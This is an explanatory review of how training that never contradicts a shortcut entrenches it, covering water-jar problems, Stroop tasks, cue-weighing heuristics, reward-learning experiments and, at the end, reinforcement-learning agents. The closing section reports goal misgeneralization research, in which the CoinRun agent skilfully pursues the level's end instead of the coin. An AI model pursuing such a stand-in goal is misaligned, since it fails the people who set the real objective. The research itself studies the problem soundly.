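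It is harder to say what practice strengthened. The set problems don't favor repeating the formula over looking afresh, since both lead to the formula, but they do favor the formula over A − C, which gives the wrong amount every time. A student who began by trying short methods would have learned that they don't work here, and a learner who weighed that evidence sensibly would also move towards the formula. To rule out this explanation, an experiment would need training problems that both methods solve, and some way to make people use the long one.

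Shulman ran a similar experiment with ten rats. They first learned to run up a short, straight path to food, and made ten runs that way. Shulman then used a harness to force each rat along a long zigzag path to the same food about fifty times. With the harness off, the rats kept taking the long path over the next ten runs, far more often than they had at the start. The short path had led to food whenever they took it, so they apparently had no evidence against it, and repetition itself seems to have strengthened the habit of taking the long one.

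The second critical pair partly tests whether extra congruent cases make a shortcut harder to unlearn. Every group met one extinction problem, but use of the short method afterwards was 73% in the group with 5 set problems and 29% in the group with 40. If only the number of conflict cases mattered, the groups should have used the short method equally often. However, most students with 40 set problems failed the extinction problem, so many of them never discovered that a short method could work.

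Later experiments examined what people do while they are stuck. Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020), in *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*, asked some participants to think aloud and found that this didn't change the size of the effect. According to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, which reviews this work, people do search for another solution but keep starting with the wrong jar. Luchins tried to break the habit by using real jars and water, with little success. Practice seems to affect which options come to mind, so someone can be willing to change methods and still not find the alternative.

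### Colour words and flankers

Water-jar students learn their formula in the laboratory, but participants in the Stroop task arrive with a shortcut, which is reading. They see a colour word and must name the colour of the ink. Reading the word gives the right answer when RED appears in red ink (a congruent case) and the wrong answer when it appears in blue (a conflict case). People are slower and less accurate on conflict cases, and psychologists call this difference interference. In the flanker task, which is similar, participants identify the middle letter in a row, and the letters on either side are assigned to either the same response or a different one.

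Interference is larger when most trials in a list are congruent than when most are conflict cases. Gratton, Coles and Donchin (1992) found this with flankers in *Optimizing the Use of Information*. In *When It Helps to Be Misled*, Logan and Zbrodoff (1979) displayed the word ABOVE or BELOW either above or below a fixed point. When most trials were conflict cases, people responded faster to conflict cases than to congruent trials.

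One explanation is that people adjust their attention, letting the word influence them when it usually matches the ink colour and trying to ignore it when it usually doesn't. The other is that they learn which response tends to go with each word. In a list with four colours where 70% of trials are congruent, the word RED appears in red ink 70% of the time and in each of the other colours 10% of the time, so "red" is a good guess before the participant has registered the ink. If only 25% of trials are congruent and the rest are evenly spread, RED appears equally often in all four colours and doesn't help predict the ink. The two lists therefore differ both in how often conflict occurs and in how well the word predicts the answer.

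Attention alone can't explain the reversal that Logan and Zbrodoff found, because people who only ignored the irrelevant information would respond equally fast on both kinds of trial. With only two positions, a word that is usually wrong is a reliable clue to the opposite position, and people can use it that way.

Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels (2003) tried to separate the explanations in *Item-Specific Control of Automatic Processes*. They mixed mostly congruent words and mostly conflicting words in a single list, so participants couldn't prepare differently for each kind. Interference was still smaller for the mostly conflicting words, which rules out a general readiness to ignore words as the cause. Jacoby and colleagues suggested that people adjust attention very quickly once they recognise the word.

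Schmidt and Besner (2008) disagreed, arguing in a paper on the Stroop effect that proportion congruent has "everything to do with contingency". If GREEN usually appears in yellow ink, someone who has learned to answer "yellow" on seeing GREEN will be fast on those conflict cases without controlling attention. Schmidt, Crump and colleagues (2007) had already shown in *Contingency Learning Without Awareness* that people learn such links. Each word in their study appeared mostly in one colour, and people responded faster when it appeared in that colour. The words had no colour meaning, so training must have created the shortcut.

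A better test of attention uses words that are congruent exactly half the time, placed among other words that make the list mostly congruent or mostly conflicting. The half-and-half words predict the same responses in both lists, so learned links between words and responses can't explain a difference in interference on those words. Bugg, Jacoby and Toth (2008), in *Multiple Levels of Control in the Stroop Task*, found no such difference. What people had learned about the other words didn't carry over to the half-and-half words.

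In some later experiments, the effect did appear on unbiased items. Bugg and Chanani (2011), in *List-Wide Control Is Not Entirely Elusive*, had people name pictures with words printed over them, and found more interference on unbiased items when the rest of the list was mostly congruent. Bugg later suggested that people adjust their attention mainly when they can't predict responses from individual words, which would explain why the effect is often absent in experiments with only a few words and colours. Another explanation, from Schmidt's (2013) *Temporal Learning and List-Level Proportion Congruency*, is that a mostly congruent list lets people settle into a fast rhythm, which a conflict case disrupts whichever word it uses. Spinelli and Lupker (2021) still found a list-wide effect after removing several of the known confounds, so some adjustment of attention seems likely, though that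 isn't what most of the older experiments measured.

These experiments show strengthening most clearly for links between individual words and responses, because the neutral words had no such links at the start. The list-wide comparisons don't settle whether strengthening occurred, because they lack a neutral baseline. Even a list with half congruent and half incongruent trials isn't neutral, because with four colours the word gives the right answer 50% of the time, twice the 25% expected from random guessing.

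### Judging from several cues

In everyday decisions, the useful information is usually spread over several cues of unequal importance. Suppose an employer rates two job candidates out of 9 on intelligence, work ethic and being easy to work with. Intelligence counts three times as much as being easy to work with, and the weight of work ethic is in between.

| | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B |
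|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Work ethic | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Easy to work with | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Weighted total | | 31 | 39 |

An employer who uses the *take-the-best* heuristic looks only at the most important cue on which the candidates differ, which here is intelligence, and hires A. An employer who weighs all the cues hires B, whose work ethic makes up for a slightly lower intelligence score. Psychologists call weighing *compensatory* because one cue can make up for another in this way. If A's work ethic had also been 8, A would have had 41 points to B's 39, and an employer using either method would have hired A.

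Take-the-best is only sometimes a shortcut in the sense used here. If the cues are yes-or-no facts with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other two combined, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as weighing all the cues. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, the two lesser cues can together outweigh the first, and the methods can disagree. A person has to learn which kind of environment they are in, and can learn it only from cases where the methods disagree.

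Rieskamp and Otto (2006) studied this learning in *SSL: A Theory of How People Learn to Select Strategies*. Participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy and were told whether they were right. Take-the-best earned more in some environments, and weighing earned more in others. In all four studies, the strategy that performed best came to predict people's choices best after enough practice, which suggests that people can use feedback to choose a strategy when the feedback distinguishes between them.

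Their theory also has consequences for training in which the strategies agree. Each strategy $i$ has an expectancy $q_i$, and a person uses it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{q_i}{\sum_j q_j}.$$

In the theory, each reward is added to the expectancy of the strategy that the person used. Both strategies would succeed in a congruent case, but only the one used gains expectancy. Suppose a person starts with an expectancy of 8 for the shortcut and 2 for the correct strategy, and so uses the shortcut 80% of the time. After 100 congruent cases that each earn 1 point, the expectancies will average 88 and 22, so the person will still use the shortcut 80% of the time on average.

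But on this theory, congruent cases make reliance on the shortcut much harder to shift later, even though they leave average reliance unchanged. Suppose every later case is a conflict case, in which the correct strategy earns 1 point and the shortcut earns nothing. A person who starts with expectancies of 8 and 2 needs about 19 conflict cases on average before the two are equal. Starting from 88 and 22, the average is about 190. A test given straight after training would miss this difference.

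The theory also implies that people's use of the shortcut will diverge. When someone happens to use a strategy early on, it gains credit, which makes them more likely to use it again. If both expectancies start at 1 and every case is congruent and earns 1 point, then in the long run a person is as likely to end up using the shortcut 5% of the time as 50% or 95%. Two people with the same starting point and the same training could develop opposite habits, while the group average stayed the same.

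Bröder and Schiffer (2006) found the slow change that the theory predicts, in *Adaptive Flexibility and Maladaptive Routines in Selecting Fast and Frugal Decision Strategies*. In two experiments, 241 participants played a stock-market game. Most settled on a strategy that suited the initial payoffs, but many kept using it after the payoffs changed. Feedback had taught them this routine when it was the better choice. The experiments don't show what purely agreeing training would have done. People don't always persist like this. When Hoffmann, Helversen and Rieskamp (2017), in *Testing learning mechanisms of rule-based judgment*, changed the importance of the cues after 200 trials, accuracy dropped and then improved again.

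A well-known experiment may have accidentally trained people only on cases that agreed with the shortcut. In *A Response-Time Approach to Comparing Generalized Rational and Take-the-Best Models…* (Bergert and Nosofsky, 2007), participants learned from feedback which of two insects was more poisonous, judging by features such as antennae and legs. At test, most participants relied on a single feature, and their response times also fitted a version of take-the-best. This looked like evidence that people naturally decide by one good reason.

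Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, point out that take-the-best and weighing gave the same answers throughout the training set. Participants could have found one feature that worked and had no reason to look further. Relying on it had never produced an error that weighing would have avoided, so it was natural to keep using it at test.

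Atun and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment where 54 participants chose between job candidates like the two above. Participants were told the weights in advance, so they didn't have to learn how important each attribute was. With three attributes, 69% of participants chose the candidate favoured by weighing on most conflict trials. Responses were also fast, typically taking about 1.5 seconds. A person who consulted one attribute at random, favouring the important ones, could produce a similar pattern of choices, but would pick the right candidate only 73% of the time with three attributes. Participants averaged 84% over the whole experiment. Some could still have been using a more careful one-attribute method, but they would then have responded faster when the candidates differed widely in opposite directions, and Atun and colleagues found no sign of this.

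The explanation for the earlier result is plausible but untested, because the two experiments differ in too many ways. They differ in whether people saw pictures of insects or numbers in a table, and in whether people had to learn the weights or were given them. Testing the explanation would require repeating the insect experiment with conflict cases added to one group's training set.

Training on conflict cases might not be enough to make everyone give up a shortcut. The candidates' scores in the 2026 experiment were random, so with three attributes the two strategies disagreed on roughly one trial in five, and participants learned after every choice whether they had been right. Nearly a third of them still sided with take-the-best on most conflict trials, and in a second experiment with 63 people, about half did. These participants were slower and less confident when the remaining attributes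 favored the other candidate, even after allowing for how close the candidates were on the main attribute. Like the experts reading box plots, they seem to have noticed the conflict, but here most of them followed the shortcut anyway.

The critique also doesn't explain why most of the insect participants settled on one feature. They may have wanted to save effort, although take-the-best isn't always easier. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, taught some people to use take-the-best and others to use *tallying*, which means counting how many cues favour each option and ignoring their importance. With seven cues in shuffled positions and two seconds to answer, people often failed to apply take-the-best but could still tally well. Finding the most important cue took time, while the cues were shown as ticks and crosses, which are easy to count at a glance. Insect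 legs and antennae are harder to tally, which may have made a single feature more attractive to the insect participants.

### When the training schedule hides a difference

Tallying itself becomes a shortcut if people learn about cues one at a time. In *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning*, Dekker (2021) ran seven experiments in which a total of 525 participants predicted good or bad weather from coloured shapes. Each of eight shapes made good weather more or less likely, with probabilities from 10% to 90%. In the basic design, one group saw one shape per trial for 400 training trials, while another saw four. Both groups then had 400 test trials with four shapes per trial.

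With a single shape on the screen, it is enough to know whether the shape means good weather or bad. A 90% shape and a 60% shape call for the same answer, so tallying and weighing never disagree. With four shapes they can. Suppose shapes that indicate good weather with probabilities of 90%, 40%, 40% and 30% appear together (in the later experiments, a shape could appear twice). Tallying counts three votes to one for bad weather. Multiplying the odds gives

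$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{7}=\frac{12}{7},$$

so good weather is in fact more likely, at about 63%.

Dekker fitted models of several strategies to each person's test choices. A flexible form of take-the-best, in which people use only the few strongest cues and learn only about those, fitted best overall in every experiment. But tallying generally fitted better after training that featured single shapes than after training with four shapes. The exceptions were an experiment with only two shapes per test trial and one that alternated training with test blocks. In the alternating experiment, people soon met cases where the strategies predicted different choices, so it makes sense that the training schedule had less effect.

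This suggests that people lean towards a rule that their training never contradicted, but the evidence is modest. The model fit shifted without a consistent loss of accuracy. In the laboratory version, the median score on four-shape trials was 66% after single-shape training and 65% after four-shape training. Both groups also found several shapes harder than one, so much of the difficulty lay in combining cues. There was also no untrained group for comparison.

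People trained only on single shapes didn't reliably improve over the 400 test trials either, although they received feedback throughout. They seem to have kept their rule despite conflicting feedback, but that feedback was noisy. The less likely weather sometimes occurred, so a person would need many surprising trials to tell whether the rule was wrong or they had just been unlucky.

A more recent study with the same kind of task, Mi and Summerfield's *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task*, reports that people who learned one cue at a time did better on later trials with several cues. They explain this with a model in which people learn partly by giving each cue credit as though the others weren't there, which works well when a cue appears alone but causes errors when several appear together. In the preprint, they used an earlier version of the model to design new training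 sets with several cues on each trial, and correctly predicted which ones would help.

Training on which tallying and weighing give the same answers may still teach people how much each cue is worth, which they need to know to weigh them. An overall test score mixes this benefit with any harm from a habit of tallying. A separate score for the test trials on which the two strategies give different answers would show whether single-cue training improves people's knowledge of the cues while also making them more likely to tally.

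## What do people do when past reward points away from the best action?

A reward heuristic is a shortcut that uses past reward to guide choices. It can fail when the best action resembles a past mistake, or when an option did well in the past only because the alternatives were poor.

### The railway game

Zhang and colleagues designed their railway game so that a sensible lesson from training would mislead players in one kind of problem. Each round lasts five moves on a grid. On each move the player can step in one of four directions or stand still, and can push cargo along the way. Moving cargo onto its target earns two points if the cargo is valuable and one if it isn't. A train advances one square per move. The player loses two points if the train hits valuable cargo, one if it hits other cargo, and four if it hits the player. Any collision stops the train.

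Training consisted of four kinds of problem:

| Share of training | What the player should do |
|---|---|
| 47% | Push cargo onto its target |
| 25% | Flip the switch to turn the train away from cargo |
| 20% | Push cargo out of the train's path |
| 8% | Nothing, because no action can prevent the collision |

Putting cargo in front of the train did not help in any of them, so a player who learned never to do it lost nothing. The conflict share in training for this rule was therefore 0.

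In a Push Sacrifice problem, following the same rule loses an extra point, because pushing less valuable cargo in front of the train loses one point instead of two. In a Switch Sacrifice problem, the player can make the same trade with the switch. Zhang and colleagues built every test problem so that the best and worst possible scores differed by one point. Points come in whole numbers, so a player could not partly solve a problem.

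In the first experiment, 255 people played 60 training rounds and then 50 test rounds. In each test round, they had to wait seven seconds before acting. They solved 94.5% of the Switch Sacrifice problems, close to their rates on the two familiar problem types in the test (94.0% and 96.0%), but only 62.5% of the Push Sacrifice problems. Novelty can't explain the difference, because neither kind of sacrifice had appeared in training.

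### Overlooked or rejected?

Zhang and colleagues think that the players who failed never thought of the push. They may instead have thought of it and rejected it, perhaps because they disliked wrecking cargo or had misunderstood the scoring. The game clearly draws on the trolley problem, in which pushing one person in front of a runaway trolley would save five. Many people consider that push and refuse to make it. Wrecking cargo doesn't raise the same moral objection, but some players might still have been squeamish about it.

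After their first success, people became 12.8 percentage points more likely to solve later Push Sacrifice problems, on top of a gradual improvement over the test. We would expect this jump if the move had not occurred to them before. But a first success also shows that the trade is worthwhile, which would help a player who had thought of the push and doubted it. Switch Sacrifice problems produced no such jump, but people solved nearly all of those, so there was little room for one.

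The other evidence comes from a second experiment, which put 136 people under time pressure in half of the design. That half gave players only seven seconds to finish each test round, while the other half kept the seven-second wait.

| Test problem | Seven-second limit | Seven-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Push Sacrifice | 36.9% | 59.7% |
| Switch Sacrifice | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Push cargo onto target | 90.2% | 93.8% |
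| Turn train away from cargo | 87.6% | 95.5% |

With more time, scores rose most on Push Sacrifice problems, by 22.8 points, compared with 12.0 for Switch Sacrifice. A large gain would be expected if players needed time to think of the push. More time should not help players who refuse to wreck cargo or don't understand the scoring.

That comparison depends on how we measure improvement, though. The extra time removed about a third of the errors on Push Sacrifice problems and about three-quarters of those on Switch Sacrifice problems. Time clearly helped people find the push, but whether it helped more with pushes than with switches is less clear. Players who had to wait still missed two pushes in five, so some may have seen the move and chosen not to make it.

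### What training did to people and to a planner

Even if players overlooked the push, the comparison with untrained players described earlier showed no sign that training was the reason. Training raised scores on Switch Sacrifice problems and left scores on Push Sacrifice problems almost unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues had thought that training might even make people worse at pushing. Their experiment was poorly suited to detecting this, because everyone played under the seven-second limit, where untrained players solved fewer than one Push Sacrifice problem in six and so could not do much worse. Repeating the comparison with the seven-second wait, when people solve more of these problems, would make a harmful effect easier to detect.

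The machine planner that Zhang and colleagues built for the same game had more room to get worse, and it did. It works in two stages:

- A neural network looks at the grid and estimates the value of each of the five possible moves. It learned to do this from 200,000 problems, mixed in the same proportions as the players' training.
- A search then simulates whole rounds, mostly choosing the move with the highest current estimate and occasionally choosing at random. After each simulated round it updates the estimates with the points earned.

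There are too many sequences of moves to try them all, so the search uses the network's ratings to decide which to try first. Those ratings also determine which mistakes the search can correct. Suppose doing nothing loses two points and a sacrifice loses one. If the network wrongly rates a sacrificing switch at 0, the search tries it early, finds that it loses a point, and still ranks it above doing nothing. If the network rates a sacrificing push at −3, the search selects doing nothing, and trying that again confirms the two-point loss without correcting the push's rating.

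Random moves can lead the planner to good actions that the network rates poorly, but slowly. The planner chooses at random a fifth of the time, so it picks each of the five moves this way about 4% of the time. If a push requires two poorly rated moves in a row, the search will try them about once in 625 simulated rounds.

The real network made errors of this kind. It was roughly accurate on familiar problems, but overrated switching in Switch Sacrifice problems and underrated pushing in Push Sacrifice problems. With few simulations, the planner did much worse on pushes than on anything else, but the gap shrank as simulations increased. When Zhang and colleagues removed the network and started all estimates at zero, the planner improved at a similar rate on all four problem types, so pushes are not inherently harder to find by search.

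The planner also matched trained people fairly closely, fitting their answers to the sacrifice problems better than either the network or the search alone. It needed about 2,800 simulated rounds to match people under time pressure and about 3,900 to match people who had to wait.

Untrained people already found pushes hard, unlike the planner without its network. If that came from experience outside the game, such as with real vehicles, the planner could still be a good model of how their habit formed, with the 60 rounds adding little to it. Or people may find pushing harder for reasons unrelated to reward, such as having to stand on the correct side of the cargo at the right moment. A game with unfamiliar actions would help decide between these explanations, especially if the experimenters could swap which action training discouraged.

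### The urge to act for a reward

Some of what people bring to a game is simpler than experience with vehicles. The prospect of reward makes them want to act, and the prospect of loss makes them want to hold back. Psychologists study these urges with go/no-go tasks, in which a person learns by trial and error whether to press a button or keep still when a particular picture appears. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, combined the two responses with two kinds of outcome:

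| Outcome at stake | Pressing is correct | Keeping still is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Winning money | Urge agrees | Urge conflicts |
| Avoiding a loss | Urge conflicts | Urge agrees |

People learned to press more easily than to keep still when they could win, and to keep still more easily than to press when they could lose. Psychologists call this a Pavlovian bias, after Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a signal for food although salivating did nothing to bring it. In the railway game, people met Push Sacrifice problems only at the test. In this experiment, they got feedback on the conflict cases from the start, but the bias still made those cases harder to learn.

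The strength of the urge depends on whether people's actions affect the outcome. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, proposed that the brain compares two ways of predicting reward. A simple predictor uses only the picture, while a more flexible one also uses the action and so has more to learn. If actions hardly affect the outcome, the extra detail is useless and the brain should rely on the simple predictor. As Dorfman and Gershman expected, the urge to approach a reward was stronger when people had little control.

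Low control resembles training that always agrees with a shortcut. When pressing and not pressing lead to much the same results, experience provides no reason to resist the urge. In the simplest Bayesian account, such experience would leave the odds between explanations unchanged, but a learner that prefers simple explanations when they predict equally well will come to rely more on the urge. Comparing low control with high control can't show on its own how much of the difference comes from low control strengthening the urge and how much from high control weakening it.

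### Knowing what causes what

People's prior knowledge can also protect them from coincidences. In *A semantic bias for accurate predictive learning in multidimensional environments* (Prentis and Bakkour, 2025), 100 people ran an imaginary robot factory. In each round, the player saw a target robot and chose two parts for a builder robot, which then produced another robot. Each part of the builder determined one part of the product, and the player earned a point for each part of the product that matched the target.

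It is hard to work out which of the builder's parts determines which part of the new robot. If a builder with a certain head and antenna produces a robot with a new head and a new antenna, the player can't tell from that round alone whether the builder's head determined the new head or the new antenna, because each round shows two true links and two coincidental ones.

For half the players, the true links stayed within one type of part, so heads made heads and antennas made antennas. For the other half they crossed types, so a head might make an arm. Prentis and Bakkour estimated how much the links that players had recently seen affected their next choices. True links had more influence, relative to coincidental ones, when heads made heads. The difference was 0.875 on the scale of their statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.187 to 1.588. (One sentence in a longer write-up states the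 opposite direction. That looks like a slip, because the coefficient there is also positive and the conclusion is the same.)

Half the targets appeared twice as often as the rest, and the advantage on these frequent targets was larger for players whose links crossed types than for players whose robots followed the heads-make-heads pattern. The players with crossed links seem to have learned more about whole robots and less about what each part did.

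Prentis and Bakkour call their two conditions congruent and incongruent, but the incongruent condition contains no conflict cases in the sense used here. When heads made arms, the coincidental links also crossed types, so a belief that like makes like favoured neither the true links nor the coincidental ones. The experiment therefore compares helpful knowledge with useless knowledge. Testing the effect of misleading knowledge would require coincidental links that stayed within a type while the true links crossed types.

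The benefit was also limited. The published reviews of Prentis and Bakkour's *Overcoming distortion in multidimensional predictive representation* (2025), the longer account of the experiment, point out that the heads-make-heads pattern gave no detectable advantage on new combinations of parts, and that about a quarter of the participants failed to learn the task. One reviewer doubted that players expected the pattern before the game, since machines often look nothing like what they make. The players may have noticed it during the game. Prentis and Bakkour replied that they would run a new experiment with longer chains of causes and ask participants how closely related they thought the parts were.

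### Better than the alternative

Experiments with meaningless symbols largely avoid the question of what people already believed. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 people choose repeatedly between two abstract symbols and learn which one paid better. There were four kinds of pair, and each symbol always appeared with the same partner. In one pair, for example, both symbols could win €1, one of them 75% of the time and the other 25%. Multiplying the amounts by the chances gives the average result of each choice:

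| What was at stake | Better symbol in the pair | Worse symbol in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Winning €1 | +75 cents | +25 cents |
| Winning 10 cents | +7.5 cents | +2.5 cents |
| Losing 10 cents | −2.5 cents | −7.5 cents |
| Losing €1 | −25 cents | −75 cents |

In training, a person could choose correctly every time by remembering only which symbol in each pair beat its partner. This shortcut always agreed with the correct strategy of choosing the symbol that pays more. Bavard and colleagues then tested people, without feedback, on all 28 possible pairings of the eight symbols. Sixteen of these pairings match a symbol that was the better one in its training pair against a symbol that was the worse one in its pair. The shortcut picks the higher-paying symbol in ten of those sixteen and the lower-paying symbol in the other six.

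People often followed the shortcut. They chose the better 10-cent winner 71% of the time when it appeared in the test, and the worse €1 winner only 41% of the time, although the €1 winner paid more than three times as much on average. Those percentages cover all the pairings each symbol appeared in, but people also preferred the 10-cent winner when they chose directly between the two. They even preferred the better 10-cent loser, which lost them money on average, to the worse 10-cent winner, which made them money.

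A small amount of relative thinking is enough to produce these reversals. Bavard and colleagues modelled the value that people assign to an outcome as a mixture,

$$R = \omega R_{\text{relative}} + (1-\omega) R_{\text{absolute}},$$

where the absolute part is the amount in euros, and the relative part is 1 for the better of the outcomes possible in that pair and 0 for the worse one. Winning €1, winning 10 cents and escaping a loss all have a relative value of 1. The better 10-cent winner is then worth $0.75\omega + 0.075(1-\omega)$ on average, and the worse €1 winner is worth 0.25 whatever ω is. People will prefer the 10-cent symbol if ω is above about 0.26. For the 10-cent loser to beat the 10-cent winner, an ω of about 0.09 is enough. The mixture fitted people's choices better than purely absolute or purely relative values did.

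Valuing outcomes this way helps people learn during training when little is at stake. They did only moderately worse with small stakes than with large ones. If only absolute amounts counted, a 10-cent win would have a tenth of the effect of a €1 win, and people would learn much more slowly when stakes were small. Relative valuation grew over training. It was stronger when people could see what the other symbol would have paid, and in people who understood the structure of the task better, so it isn't simply a result of inattention.

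The symbols meant nothing to people before training, so training must have created the preferences between them. The railway game does not support as strong a conclusion. But people may already have had the general habit of comparing an outcome with its alternatives, so the same reasoning does not show that training created it.

Some preferences that training creates this way fade slowly. In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017), people kept getting feedback after the experimenters changed the pairs of symbols. When one symbol in a new pair was better, they took several trials to learn to choose it. In other new pairs, they still showed a slight preference for the symbol with the higher relative value late in the test.

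### Comparison or repetition

Habit could explain these results even if people don't store relative values. Suppose symbol A gives a reward 70% of the time and its partner 50%, while symbol C also gives a reward 70% of the time but its partner only 20%. People tend to prefer C to A later, although the two have the same reward rate. One explanation is that C beat its partner by more. But C's advantage is also easier to discover, so people will have chosen C more often during training and may have got into the habit of choosing it.

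Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, tested the habit explanation on nine new datasets from 351 people and six older ones from 350, including those of Bavard and colleagues. Their model learns from absolute rewards and becomes more likely to repeat any choice it has made in the same setting. It accounted for the data better than all the versions of relative valuation they tried, and better than a model in which people reward themselves internally for reaching a goal, such as picking the best option available. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) had argued for this kind of internal-reward explanation, though in one of its comparisons that explanation did only slightly better than relative valuation.

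If people store relative values, extra training that agrees with a shortcut should stop mattering once they know how each pair compares, but if repetition is responsible, every further use of the shortcut strengthens it, even when there is nothing left to learn. Shulman's rats kept taking the long path to food, as the repetition explanation implies. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by making some people choose a symbol many extra times while showing everyone the same outcomes.

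In *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (Hayes and Touchard, 2026), 50 people learned about similar pairs of symbols while a camera tracked their eyes. In one test, they chose between a symbol that averaged 18 points and had been the better of its pair, and one that averaged 21 and had been the worse of its pair. People were accurate when relative and absolute value agreed, but much less accurate when the two conflicted, as in this choice. The longer they looked at a symbol, the more likely they were to choose it, even after accounting for what they had learned about its value.

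Language models have shown the same weakness. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave five tasks of this kind to four models, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models read a record of earlier outcomes and chose between imaginary slot machines, without any further training. One version of the record listed only the outcomes, and another added explicit comparisons between them.

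| | Plain record | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original sets | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Accuracy on the test of all pairings | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Chose the option with higher relative value | 69.8% | 82.9% |

The comparisons added no information, because the larger number was already clear from the numbers themselves. They still made the models better at practised choices and worse at the test, so drawing attention to a shortcut can be enough to increase reliance on it. The effect varied between models. GPT-4 was the most accurate at the test, and Llama 2 improved slightly with the comparisons.

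### Planning when early rewards mislead

In the symbol experiments, nothing in training contradicted the shortcut. Other experiments have studied a planning shortcut, judging a route by its first reward, and varied how badly it misleads.

Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, used a game in which the player moves a spider three steps through a web with six possible routes. Every stop hides a gain or a loss, and before moving, the player can pay a dollar to reveal any stop. The order in which people reveal stops indicates how they plan. A short-sighted planner reveals the nearest stops, while a far-sighted planner starts with the final destinations and works backwards.

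*Measuring and modelling how people learn how to plan* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2021) lists the possible reward amounts for each of the game's three versions. If the game draws the amount at every stop independently, an early reward doesn't predict a later one, but it can still predict the route's total. The last column gives the correlation between the early reward and the total, which follows from the possible amounts.

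| Version | First stop | Second stop | Third stop | Correlation of first reward with total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes shrink | ±24 or ±48 | ±4 or ±8 | ±2 or ±4 | 0.98 |
| Stakes stay level | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 | 0.58 |
| Stakes grow | ±2 or ±4 | ±4 or ±8 | ±24 or ±48 | 0.08 |

After practice, people's planning largely suited the version of the game they had played. Jain and colleagues classified 53.4% of plans as short-sighted when the stakes shrank and 4.7% when they grew. With growing stakes, 62.9% of plans started from the final destinations. When the stakes stayed level, 46.8% of plans were short-sighted, although other ways of planning scored better.

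The level version offers only a rough baseline for the other two, because people practised there too and short-sighted planning worked moderately well. Short-sighted planning was only slightly more common when early rewards were an excellent guide than when they were a mediocre one, and it nearly vanished when they were useless. This suggests that the difference came mostly from the misleading version driving people away from the shortcut, and that the agreeable version did little to strengthen it. Paying to look may also have made people plan less than they otherwise would.

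Not everyone adapted. He and colleagues followed 174 people, 58 in each of the three versions, through 35 rounds. Good strategies became more common in all three versions, and poor ones became rarer except when the stakes stayed level. But in the final round, 11 of the 58 people who played with growing stakes were still using a poor strategy, such as moving without looking at anything. Nine of those 11 had started with a poor strategy and changed it at most once.

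A model fitted to their scores suggested that these people rarely experimented with other ways of planning. Their mistakes lowered their scores in every round, but someone who never looks at the distant stops doesn't find out how much better the other routes were. The railway planner had the same problem with pushes it seldom simulated. Feedback on the planning itself might help more than feedback on its results, which is the idea behind the computer tutor in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022).

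## When do game-playing agents pursue a stand-in for the goal?

People bring years of experience to an experiment, so it is often unclear whether training gave them a shortcut or only failed to remove one. A game-playing agent, a program that learns a game by reinforcement learning, usually starts with random settings and plays about as well as chance. If it later follows a shortcut skilfully, it learned to do so in training, although its network's design may have made some shortcuts easier to learn than others. Researchers can also train the same agent hundreds of times, changing one detail each time.

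### The coin at the end of the level

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of Langosco and colleagues' paper on the mouse and the cheese, gave the first demonstrations of an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Its best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right. It then played new levels with the coin placed at random in a reachable spot. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

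Koch and colleagues found that the agent missed coins less often than it would have if it couldn't see them, so the coin influenced its behavior a little.

They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time. Agents trained with 2% random coins ran past the coin to the end of the level only about a third as often as agents trained with none. This is a large effect for a small change, since an agent that ignored every random coin would have lost at most 2% of the available reward. Under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, training can leave small losses like this uncorrected. Agents also died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common, which may account for part of the improvement, since an agent that dies early can't run past the coin.

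The share of training games that conflicted with the shortcut was actually a little under 2%, because some randomly placed coins lie on the way to the end. Even if every game had lasted 1,000 steps, training would have included 200,000 games, about 4,000 of them with a randomly placed coin. We can't tell from this experiment whether the share or the number of such games mattered. A 2% share also isn't enough in every game. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, agents kept running to the corner until about 10% of the mazes conflicted with that habit.

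### What the agent had learned instead

The CoinRun agent could have been trying to get to the end of the level or to reach the wall there, or it could have just been moving right. The agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that predicted how much reward was still to come. During training, the critic's predictions guided changes to the actor.

Koch and colleagues found that the critic's predictions for 950 images from the game were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no clear difference. They then changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed these predictions would have stopped there, but the agent kept going through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

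The actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall. Correcting the critic alone might therefore not correct the agent's behaviour.

### Wider regions and spare keys

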